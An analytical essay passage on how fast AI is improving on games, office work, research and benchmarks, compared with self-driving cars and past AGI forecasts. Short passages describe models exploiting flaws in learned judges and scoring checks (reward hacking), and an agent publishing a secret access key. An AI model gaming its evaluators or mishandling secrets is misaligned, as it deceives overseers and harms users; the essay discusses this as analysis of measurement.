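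In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software made for the test or containing knowledge of it, but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The distinction matters because a harness built around particular games may not help on others. In an earlier experiment, Opus 4.6 used a harness that researchers had built around a few public games, and its score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. OpenAI's memory features contain no knowledge of the games, so they are closer to letting a person remember the previous five minutes.

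TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that only the 62.7% can be compared with Sol's 7.8%. But the 99.9% is a better guide to whether a machine can learn an unfamiliar game, because nobody would use the model without its memory. Earlier models would also have scored higher with a decent memory, as Sol did, so models' ability to learn new games probably rose less abruptly than the official scores.

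With the memory features on, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need far more trial and error than people, even once they could finish the games. The result is strong evidence against the view that poor sample efficiency is built into these systems, although the count excludes pretraining, just as counts of human practice exclude what people learn in childhood.

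People still cost much less than AI. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt. Chollet's measure counts only actions, so these costs don't affect the score.

### Did the developers practise on similar games?

A mundane explanation would be that the developers trained their models on thousands of games like these. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something similar happened with the first two versions, whether deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC numbering of colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt hadn't mentioned that numbering. Keeping the test puzzles private offers little protection if a model has practised on a vast number of similar ones.

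For the third version, the best evidence comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and roughly tied with models it had easily beaten on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and Ning thought the pattern was consistent with training on games of that type.

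Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game may be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved on Witness in general, but by much less.

Practice on similar games probably explains a good part of Opus 5's lead, and some of the gain was probably broader. There is less evidence about Astra because OpenAI has not described what games it trained on. The private games were meant to differ from the public ones, which makes narrow practice less useful, but a developer who generates enough varied games will eventually cover much of what the designers could think of.

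If practice explains nearly all of it, the data-scarcity argument still holds in principle, because the models did need examples. In practice, it would matter less for tasks like these. Developers could make the missing examples within months of learning what the test looked like, because a computer can run such a game and detect when a level is finished. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and noted that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world.

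### From checkable to uncheckable work

If practice on problems with right answers also improves work without them, the shortage of feedback in law or management matters less than it seems.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models trained to reason and found that most of those that did well in mathematics did not transfer their gains to other subjects. The training method made a large difference. To isolate its effect, the researchers trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems, one by having it imitate a stronger model's solutions and the other by reinforcement learning on the final answers.

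| | Before training | Copying solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| Four tests needing little reasoning, average | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Copying raised the mathematics score almost as much as reinforcement learning did, but it damaged much of the model's other performance. This is probably because copying pulls a model towards somebody else's way of writing, while reinforcement learning adjusts solutions the model already produces. Huan and colleagues found that copying changed the model's choice of words much more, even on questions unrelated to mathematics.

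This suggests that reasoning skills transfer to other tasks, but it doesn't settle the question, because a computer marked all of these tests, including those that needed little reasoning. The study shows transfer only from some checkable tasks to others.

Yin and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics with checked answers and on ordinary, open-ended chat requests. The chat requests have no right answer, so the replies were scored by a reward model, a network that has learned from human preferences which of two replies people tend to like. The last two columns show how often another AI model, used as a judge, rated the trained model's replies above those of an older system.

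| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 71.6% | 4.3% | 26.5% |
| 5,000 mathematics problems, checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% | 64.2% |
| 230,000 questions in many subjects, checked answers | 77.0% | 30.3% | 65.0% |
| 5,000 chat requests, reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% | 79.4% |

Mathematics practice made the model better at conversation. But the starting model had only learned to continue text, so part of the gain may have come from learning to answer questions at all. The third row suggests that the gain has a limit, because practice on 46 times as many checked questions barely improved conversation further. Improving beyond that limit required a reward that measured what readers like.

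Training on chat also raised the mathematics score nearly as much as training on mathematics did, although the reward model was never given a correct answer. This is evidence against the idea that progress in mathematics depends on checkable rewards. Most of the gain in this experiment probably came from getting the model to use what it had learned in pretraining, and either reward was good enough for that. Training with checked answers still led to a slightly higher score on the AIME, 14.3% to 11.7%. The largest developers train for far longer on far harder problems, where a reward model that can only tell whether an answer is plausible is likely to be less useful.

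So developers can often use a learned judge where no checker exists, and several groups are trying to build better judges. *Writing-Zero* trains a model to compare two pieces of creative writing and uses its verdicts as the reward. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) aims for a reward that recognises expert writing, and observes that models trained without a reliable check tend to write fluent but bad prose. A model trained against a learned judge will exploit the judge's faults, much as AlphaZero would have exploited an error in its chess simulator. If the judge slightly prefers long and confident replies, the model will learn to write long-winded, confident ones.

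A learned judge also needs training data. People can compare two chat replies in a minute, so companies were able to collect millions of such comparisons. Comparing two plans for reorganising a hospital would take several years, and the hospital can try only one of them.

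## Office work and the comparison of progress across domains

Few office jobs involve decisions that take as long to judge as the reorganisation of a hospital, but many share some of the same difficulty. Accountants, claims handlers and project managers leave fewer useful records than programmers do, even though they do nearly all their work on computers. They produce plenty of files, but few of these would teach a system how to do the job.

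### Why office work is short of data

Data on office work is scarce largely because of privacy. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduces a test of the same name, built by XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, that measures how well AI systems operate ordinary software. The paper explains that companies rarely share complete workflows because these contain sensitive data and depend on private software or the conventions of one profession. People mostly publish beginners' tutorials and answers to isolated problems.

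Even a complete recording of somebody's screen would miss some of the information they used. If a manager writes "send Anna the usual figures", the recording shows which file the manager's assistant attached, but not that Anna had asked in the corridor for last month's version. METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, similarly says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with a project. METR's own test tasks don't, so it compares them to work given to a new employee or a freelancer.

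Long projects also produce few examples. The small language model that Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics made about 61,000 attempts in three hours. If each attempt were a two-month project, the same number would take about 10,000 years of work.

The feedback may also never show whether the work was good. Sales can rise after an advertising campaign because a competitor closed, and two lawyers can disagree about whether a memo gives good advice.

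Data and feedback are scarcer for some kinds of office work than for others. A company that processes invoices has thousands of past examples and quickly learns when it has paid the wrong amount. Companies also hold huge private archives of emails, drafts and customer requests. Some of the shortage therefore exists because AI developers don't have permission to use this data, and it could ease quickly if employers decided to share.

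### Paying experts and building practice offices

Developers can hire people to produce the missing examples. Mercor, an American company that recruits professionals for this, said in October 2025 that it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. That comes to roughly 18,000 hours a day, or 6.4 million a year. At that pace, it would take about 1,500 years to produce ten billion hours, the low end of Reed's guess for replacing the internet's programming data.

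Mercor has competitors, but even in a market twenty times its size, paid experts would need most of a century to recreate for law or management what the internet supplied for programming. They may not have to, because pretraining already covers a good deal of both fields, and a marking scheme that takes an expert a day to write can be used to score thousands of attempts.

Buying finished work is much cheaper than commissioning new work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought samples of past projects from freelancers for an average of $41 each. The projects they used had cost an average of $633 to produce. At that price, a million samples would cost $41 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. But each sample consisted of the client's brief, the input files and the final product, without the steps in between. Many samples were also unusable. The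 researchers collected 550 from freelancers and ended up with 240 projects, including some from other sources.

The alternative is to build a practice environment, a copy of workplace software where a system can make mistakes harmlessly and have its work scored. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

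OSWorld 2.0 was built to test models rather than train them, but it gives a good idea of how much work it takes to build a training environment for office tasks. Its builders made working copies of 31 websites, including an email service and a bank, and filled them with records whose names, dates and amounts had to be consistent. In some tasks a new message arrives halfway through, and in others a simulated user can answer questions. Each task has an average of about 27 checks, most of which a program carries out by inspecting the final state of the computer.

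Two people then did every task to confirm it was possible, and AI agents tried it so the builders could look for loopholes. For instance, if a task asked for the shortest walking route but the program checked only the places along the way, a driving route would get credit.

The builders also asked a language model to propose tasks. Its proposals often had unrealistic files, unrelated steps or loopholes in the scoring, so a small group of trained people devised about 90% of the final set. Creating a believable office still takes a lot of human work, whereas a developer can generate a new chess position with almost no effort.

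### Results on realistic work

Three tests are designed to measure how much of this work AI systems can do. Each uses a different definition of success, so only the changes within each row of the table are meaningful.

| Test | Typical human time | Meaning of success | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | About 7 hours | Experts rate the work as good as a professional's, or better | 47.6% (September 2025) | 70.9% (December 2025) |
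| Remote Labor Index | 11.5 hours | A reasonable client would accept the work in place of a professional's | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 1.6 hours | The system passes every check | 20.6% (June 2026) | 31% to 44% (November 2026) |

OpenAI built GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The scores in the table are OpenAI's, for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.2. More recent results come from a variant run by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models. In September 2026 it gave Claude Fable 5.1 a rating of 1,853, 130 points above Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, Fable 5.1's work would beat Fable 5's in about two comparisons out of three. The rating is based on comparisons between models, so it doesn't measure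 how often they match a professional.

The Remote Labor Index has 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, animation and product design. Human evaluators compare each result with the professional's version. In the autumn of 2025, the best AI systems scored nearly 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on this test. A likely reason for the difference is that many of the projects require drawings, models or video made with specialised software. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as covering the kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web. Missing context can't explain much of the difference, because the freelancers supplied a full brief and all the necessary files.

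Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.) That is about 38 projects instead of 6, far too large a rise to be luck. But the testers had also improved the set-up, so better models explain only part of the rise. They gave the systems more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and added a second AI agent to criticise the first agent's work. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, while the other models had $50.

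The testers also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. They tuned it until it matched people's verdicts on older models, then used it on two newer ones:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but it had used an image generator to make it, and its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, which current systems do badly. If a developer used such a judge's scores as a reward, training would favour convincing fakes. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may be useful for choosing between them.

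OSWorld 2.0 contains 108 tasks. In one, a system has to complete a travel expenses claim by following a company's instructions, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges, looking up an employee's details in an old report and noticing any discrepancies in the evidence. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks but passed enough individual checks for a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored 83.5% on the earlier OSWorld test, whose tasks each take a person about two minutes.

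The agents could usually click the right buttons and write working code. They failed because they forgot instructions, overlooked messages that arrived while they were working, guessed instead of asking the user, and didn't check the result. The models the researchers analysed spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or repairing mistakes. In one case an agent published a software project without noticing that it contained a secret access key.

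Attempts cost about $72 each, or $350 per completed task. That is expensive for an hour and a half of office work, and the user would still have to find out which attempts had failed. But the price is dropping. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks published scores, the company Simular reported completing 28.25% of the tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per success. Simular helped build the test and ran its own system on it, so an outside check would be useful.

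The highest recent score on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard is 44.3%, by Claude Opus 5. The leaderboard also lists the same model with the same settings at 31.4%, without explanation, but Steel.dev notes that the tasks and grading changed between releases. Some companies publish only partial scores, which are much higher. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on a subset of the tasks.

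In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) of the research institute Epoch AI examined GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness. But they consider the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession.

### When judgment is most of the job

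Research has less certain goals than most freelance projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that the main difficulty is now choosing and interpreting experiments rather than carrying them out.

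METR found something similar when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks required judging quality, which is harder to reward than a correct answer.

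### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks and Tesla

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) is the most direct comparison of progress in driving with progress in other fields. It measures each field by its time horizon, the length of task that an AI system has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would need.

METR assumed that longer tasks are harder, and described the chance of success with a logistic curve:

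P = c + (1 - c) / (1 + e^(-β × log₂(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's time horizon, and c is the chance of guessing correctly, such as 1/4 on a question with four choices. If guessing is impossible and t equals h, then P is 50%. The number β measures how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In METR's software tests, β averaged about 0.6, so doubling the length of a task divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A system with a one-hour horizon would then succeed at 77% of 15-minute tasks, 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

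METR estimated both h and β where it had scores for individual tasks or levels of difficulty. Where it had only a total score, it assumed β was 0.6 and looked for the h that predicted the score. It measured the trend using only the models that had set a new record.

Driving needed another method, because a car's journey has no natural length at which it counts as finished. METR used disengagements, the moments when a Tesla's driver-assistance software stops driving or the driver takes over. Suppose disengagements happen at a constant rate, on average once every k minutes. The chance of driving for t minutes without one is e^(-t/k), and setting this to 50% gives:

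t = k × ln 2 ≈ 0.69k

METR assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. A car that averaged 100 city miles between disengagements would therefore average 200 minutes between them, and its time horizon would be about 139 minutes.

| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
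| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla's driving software | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Driving was by far the slowest of these to improve. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential. It left out video, because the length of a video hardly affected whether models could answer questions about it. It also found that o1, an OpenAI model, did about as well on expensive freelance programming jobs as on cheap ones, so measuring horizons in dollars would not have worked either.

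A forecast depends heavily on which of these rates it uses. A ten-thousandfold improvement, or four of Karpathy's nines, takes about 13.3 doublings. At Tesla's rate of one doubling every 20 months, that would take about 22 years. At one doubling every four months, it would take about 4.4 years.

### Problems with the driving comparison

METR acknowledges that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the necessary data, so METR tracked Tesla instead. In the other fields, it tracked whichever model held the record. The 20-month figure therefore applies to Tesla's software and may be wrong for driving as a whole.

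METR's rate also conflicts with Karpathy's rough guess, which implied one nine every 20 to 30 months. One nine is 3.3 doublings, or about 66 months at METR's rate, though Karpathy was talking about an earlier period. METR's data came from surveys and tracking apps used by Tesla owners, who choose when to switch the software on. If they used newer versions on harder roads, the software improved faster than the figures suggest.

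More fundamentally, Tesla's horizon mainly measures reliability, while a software horizon mainly measures how complicated a problem the system can solve. METR explains in its guidance on its software tests that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row are still one-hour tasks, because anyone could divide them up. A four-hour drive is closer to such a sequence than to a four-hour programming problem, since little of what happens in the first hour matters in the fourth.

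The logistic curve can convert growth in the horizon into a reduction in the odds of failure. At a β of 0.6, every doubling of the horizon divides the odds of failing a given short task by 1.8. Cutting those odds ten-thousandfold would take about 15 doublings, or five years at four months each. So the contrast with Tesla's 22 years remains after this conversion, but only if the curve holds for very rare failures. METR doesn't publish horizons at 99% success because they would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

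The rest of the data is also rough. For one mathematics test, METR estimated human times from one researcher who timed himself on 28 problems. The data included almost nothing on management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States. METR also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work, because developers can run and score them cheaply and so can train on similar tasks.

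### Software horizons since 2025

METR's software horizons have grown so quickly that its tests no longer measure them well. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its next update, appeared in November. According to Newsroom America, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

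The exact horizons depend heavily on the choice of tasks. On METR's original set, GPT-5 had an estimated horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set in January, that estimate rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The growth rate of time horizons is more dependable than their length. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a plausible error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size is much too small to explain why computer-use horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

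Doublings may not all be equally difficult, however. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same is true of office software, computer use may have kept pace with programming in 2025 partly because its time horizon was passing through this easier range.

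### Does messiness lower the level or the rate?

Suppose messy work has a horizon 50 times shorter than programming, which puts it 5.6 doublings behind. If both horizons double every four months, messy work remains about two years behind. If the horizon for messy work doubles only every 20 months, as it did for Tesla's software, messy work will need more than nine years to reach programming's current level, and programming will be much further ahead by then. The data-scarcity argument therefore supports long forecasts only if messiness slows the rate of doubling.

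There is strong evidence that messiness lowers the level of AI performance. In METR's first study of time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) counted how many of 16 features of messy work each task had, such as surroundings that change by themselves or mistakes that can't be undone. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, even after allowing for the tasks' length. When METR later tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on programming tasks from real projects, it passed the automatic tests in 38% of its attempts, but none of its work was ready to use because of poor documentation, missing tests and similar faults.

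There is less evidence about the rate of improvement, and it is mixed. Kwa, West and colleagues found that performance improved about as fast on their messier tasks as on cleaner ones. The comparison of nine benchmarks gave the same result for computer use.

The newer OSWorld scores allow a rough update. Dividing 100 minutes by 50 puts the computer-use horizon at about two minutes in March 2025. If Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks with a typical length of 96 minutes and β was 0.6, its horizon in June 2026 was about 20 minutes. That is a tenfold increase in 15 months, or one doubling every four and a half months. METR's software horizon had meanwhile reached at least 16 hours, again about 50 times longer. On this estimate, AI's horizon for office software was still far shorter than for programming but was growing at about the same rate.

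The estimate relies on a curve that fits these tasks imperfectly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed only 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, fewer than the curve predicts, and none that take more than about two and three quarter hours. No single time horizon can describe performance on the Remote Labor Index, where systems succeeded as often on long projects as on short ones. This is because they could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe a piece of music that a professional would write down quickly.

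The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI systems are also improving more slowly at real work. He cites OpenAI's records of internal tasks, in which the length of task that its systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is important evidence because nobody designed the tasks to be easy to score. But four months is a short period, and the tasks weren't a fixed set. As the systems improved, staff may have given them harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

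Messiness probably lowers performance much more than it slows improvement, at least for work that somebody can turn into a test. Scores on the Remote Labor Index and OSWorld 2.0 both started low and rose quickly, which is hard to explain otherwise. The question is still open for messier work. On the 16-point messiness scale, METR's tasks averaged about 3 and none scored above 8, while Kwa, West and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

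## Forecasts of general AI that used driving as a guide

Several forecasters have used the history of self-driving cars to judge when general AI will arrive. None of their dates for general AI has come yet, but most of these forecasters also made predictions about driving, and the dates for some of those predictions have passed.

### A lower bound with a date

Brooks argued in 2019 that AGI cannot arrive before machines can drive. To estimate a date, Brooks used a forecast by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project and was then running a start-up called Aurora. Urmson had said that driverless cars would join the roads gradually "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this to mean cars that can drive anywhere a person can, which put their arrival between 2049 and 2069, and AGI later still.

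That bound rules out the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 and the view of 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference, who expected it within five to ten years. But Brooks also called a group of 18 experts "wildly optimistic", although their average date was 2099, thirty years after the latest date in Urmson's range. That conclusion also depends on the assumption that driving is a very low bound and AGI is much harder, which Brooks stated but did not argue for.

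Brooks's predictions about driving itself have a mixed record. In 2019, when Musk was promising a million robotaxis within a year or so, Brooks correctly predicted that at the end of 2020 no Tesla taxis would be carrying the public on ordinary streets without a safety driver.

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reviews predictions he made in 2018. One was that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He concedes that Waymo has a service that looks and feels like this in San Francisco, eight years early, but he hesitates to count it because remote staff help the cars. He says people believe this happens every few miles. In California's later figures, cars stopped for assistance once every 204 miles, but those figures exclude advice given to moving cars.

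Brooks also wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States, and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. Tesla began driverless operation in Austin that month, and by September it offered driverless rides in six cities, according to RTTNews' *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Brooks's prediction that driverless taxis will not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028 looks much safer, because Waymo would have to roughly triple its number of cities in 2027 to prove him wrong.

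Brooks has therefore predicted the slow spread of driverless taxis more accurately than the arrival of the first good service. His bound on AGI depends on cars that can drive anywhere, which nobody has built.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is a more detailed forecast, written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below human cost, which it sets at $25 an hour. It lists ten conditions for such AI to exist by 2043 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have been met.

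| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
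| War does not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
| Economic depressions do not derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Driving is part of their case for the first two estimates. They call driving "child's play" compared with AGI and list 31 predictions about self-driving cars, going back to 1940, of which they mark 27 as too optimistic and four as undecided. They also cite slow progress in walking robots, in reading medical scans and in simulating a worm with only 302 neurons. They argue that if an ordinary job with plenty of data takes this long, a job with very little data, such as summer camp counsellor, will be much harder.

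Their evidence that driving is easy includes experiments in which rats and goldfish learned to steer small vehicles. These experiments show that animals can learn crude driving quickly, but they are poor evidence about how easy it is to reach the reliability a taxi needs.

For the second condition, they compare AlphaZero's nine hours of chess with Waymo's 14 years of work on driving. AlphaZero's practice was cheap, while Waymo had to pay for cars, test drivers and data labelers. They think most skilled work is more like driving than chess. Their example is a chef who bakes a hundred soufflés, changing the method after each one. A faster computer would not speed this up, because each soufflé still has to bake. People take 20 to 30 years to become experts, so a machine that learned at human speed could miss the 2043 deadline even if somebody invented it well before then.

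They see three possible ways around this: simulating the tasks, recording huge numbers of people at work, or having many machines practise at once and share what they learn. They think success by 2043 is less likely than not.

The soufflé argument applies to skills that nobody has written down and take a long time to practise. It is weaker for skills with a large written record, since pretraining lets a model absorb in months what a person would need many lifetimes to read. Copying also helps a great deal, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves point out that developers could train one AI to the level of a chemistry graduate and then have copies specialise in different fields.

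Driving affects their final estimate less than the space they give it suggests. Even if the first two probabilities were both 100%, the result would be only 1.7%. The largest reduction comes from the cost of running an AGI, which they base mainly on estimates of the brain's computing power. They acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities will almost certainly give a low number.

### The same difficulty counted more than once

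Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had lost several bets on self-driving cars, debated the forecast with Sanders online in 2023. He objected that the paper uses driving as evidence for too many separate claims, namely that current algorithms are inadequate, that current computers are too small and that learning from the real world is too slow. Any one of these problems could explain why driving was hard, so he questioned how driving could be independent evidence for all three.

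The objection matters because each probability in the table assumes that the earlier conditions hold. The second estimate therefore assumes that researchers have found the right algorithms. If progress on driving was slow because those algorithms did not exist, it is weak evidence of how fast machines would learn with them. The objection alone does not justify short forecasts, though, because raising the second estimate from 40% to 70% would raise the final figure only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

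Sanders also claimed less about learning speed than the objection implies. He argued that slow learning was a real possibility, and that leaving the condition out would amount to assigning it zero probability.

### The small computers in cars

Christiano's other argument used the paper's own figures for computing power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. Christiano read them as giving less than a 15% chance that machines could match a brain by 2043 with only 10^17 operations a second. He counted driving as a tenth of a brain, or 10^16 operations a second, because it uses many of the brain's main abilities, including sight, prediction and control. He put the computers in self-driving cars at about 10^14, a hundredth of that.

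Under the paper's assumptions, the cars should have failed because their computers were not powerful enough, however much data they had. Their failure would therefore not be evidence about algorithms or data. If they succeeded, the paper's estimate of the computing power AGI needs would probably be too high.

Sanders called this an excellent argument and said perhaps he should change his estimate, but was reluctant to. He replied that the cars were still far worse than people at many parts of driving. They took much longer to learn, and had trouble with crowded parking lots, unusual signs, unmapped routes, heavy snow and a firefighter waving traffic around a burning car. He thought handling these situations might take many times more computing power. A system that has learned one route may drive it well, while a person can also drive other routes. Sanders guessed that brittle driving might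 need 0.1% of a human brain and robust driving 10%.

This reply only partly works. By the paper's estimate, 0.1% of a brain is 10^17 to 10^18 operations a second, at least a thousand times what Christiano thought the cars had. Sanders also pointed out that the paper's estimate was uncertain by about four orders of magnitude in either direction, so 10^14 would be surprising but possible. Driving is weak evidence either way because the uncertainty is so large.

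Later events are evidence against one part of the reply. Sanders said he would not expect a Waymo car to do well in a new city, let alone a new country. Waymo has since added at least twelve cities in less than two years, and Wayve adapted its British system to American roads with 500 hours of local data.

Limits on computer size are another reason driving may be a poor guide to other work, since they would slow progress on self-driving but not on automating office work. Readers of a July 2023 post by Paul Christiano pointed out that developers can keep making language models bigger because they run in data centres, while a car has to carry its computer. One reader calculated that Tesla's chip used 36 watts, or about two thirds of 1% of the car's range. A computer ten times larger would use more than 6% of the range and might add thousands of dollars to the car's price.

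### Sanders's tests for 2030

Christiano also asked how progress in driving would affect the forecast. Sanders answered by naming outcomes to look for by 2030, so his position is unusually easy to check.

| Outcome by 2030 | Effect on his view of AGI | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis still struggle with crowded parking lots and rare situations | Less likely | They still struggle with some rare situations |
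| Taxis are widespread in the United States, but rare in most of the world, and few private cars drive themselves | No change | Closest to the current trend |
| Cars are better than people on many measures, not only crashes | More likely | Good evidence only for crashes |
| Cars quickly learn new signs and rules, and spread rapidly across all countries | Much more likely | Fast growth in American cities, slow growth abroad |

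He added that if most cars and trucks still had human drivers in 2043, he would take it as a strong sign that AGI had not arrived.

Construction zones are the clearest recent example of the first outcome. Waymo recalled 3,900 cars in June 2026 because a software fault could lead them into closed construction zones on freeways, according to LBC's *Transport Secretary discusses London trials of self-driving Waymo cars amid California ban*. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into another such zone. Auto Express's *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (2026) reports that another Waymo car tried to get past a line of police vehicles that was slowing traffic. California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and the company then suspended freeway driving everywhere else. As with the school buses, Waymo knew about the construction-zone problem and had tried to fix it.

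Brooks describes an incident on his street in November 2025. A delivery truck was unloading a pallet that stuck out past the truck's side, and an empty Waymo car tried to squeeze through the gap. Brooks stood in front of the car until it backed away, but it tried twice more before turning around, probably with help from remote staff. He thinks any human driver would have understood the situation and turned around. This is one story from a critic, but it is the kind of failure Sanders had in mind.

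The third outcome requires more than a low crash rate, because a car can avoid crashes by driving slowly or choosing easy routes. CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026) reports Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 249 million miles. Nobody has published comparable figures for route choice, speed or the ability to stop where the passenger wants. Brooks complains that Waymo cars rarely drop him right at his house.

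The evidence on the fourth outcome differs between the United States and other countries. Waymo opened in four American cities in the first half of September 2026, the fourth being Las Vegas (Popa, 2026, *Waymo opens driverless rides in Las Vegas, its fourth new US city*). But its London service, planned for the same month, did not open for lack of permits, and Auto Express does not expect it before 2027. Waymo also plans to open in Madrid and Tokyo in 2027 and in Toronto in 2028. Uber and Wayve started a taxi service in London in September, but the Associated Press reports in *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) that a driver sits ready to intervene.

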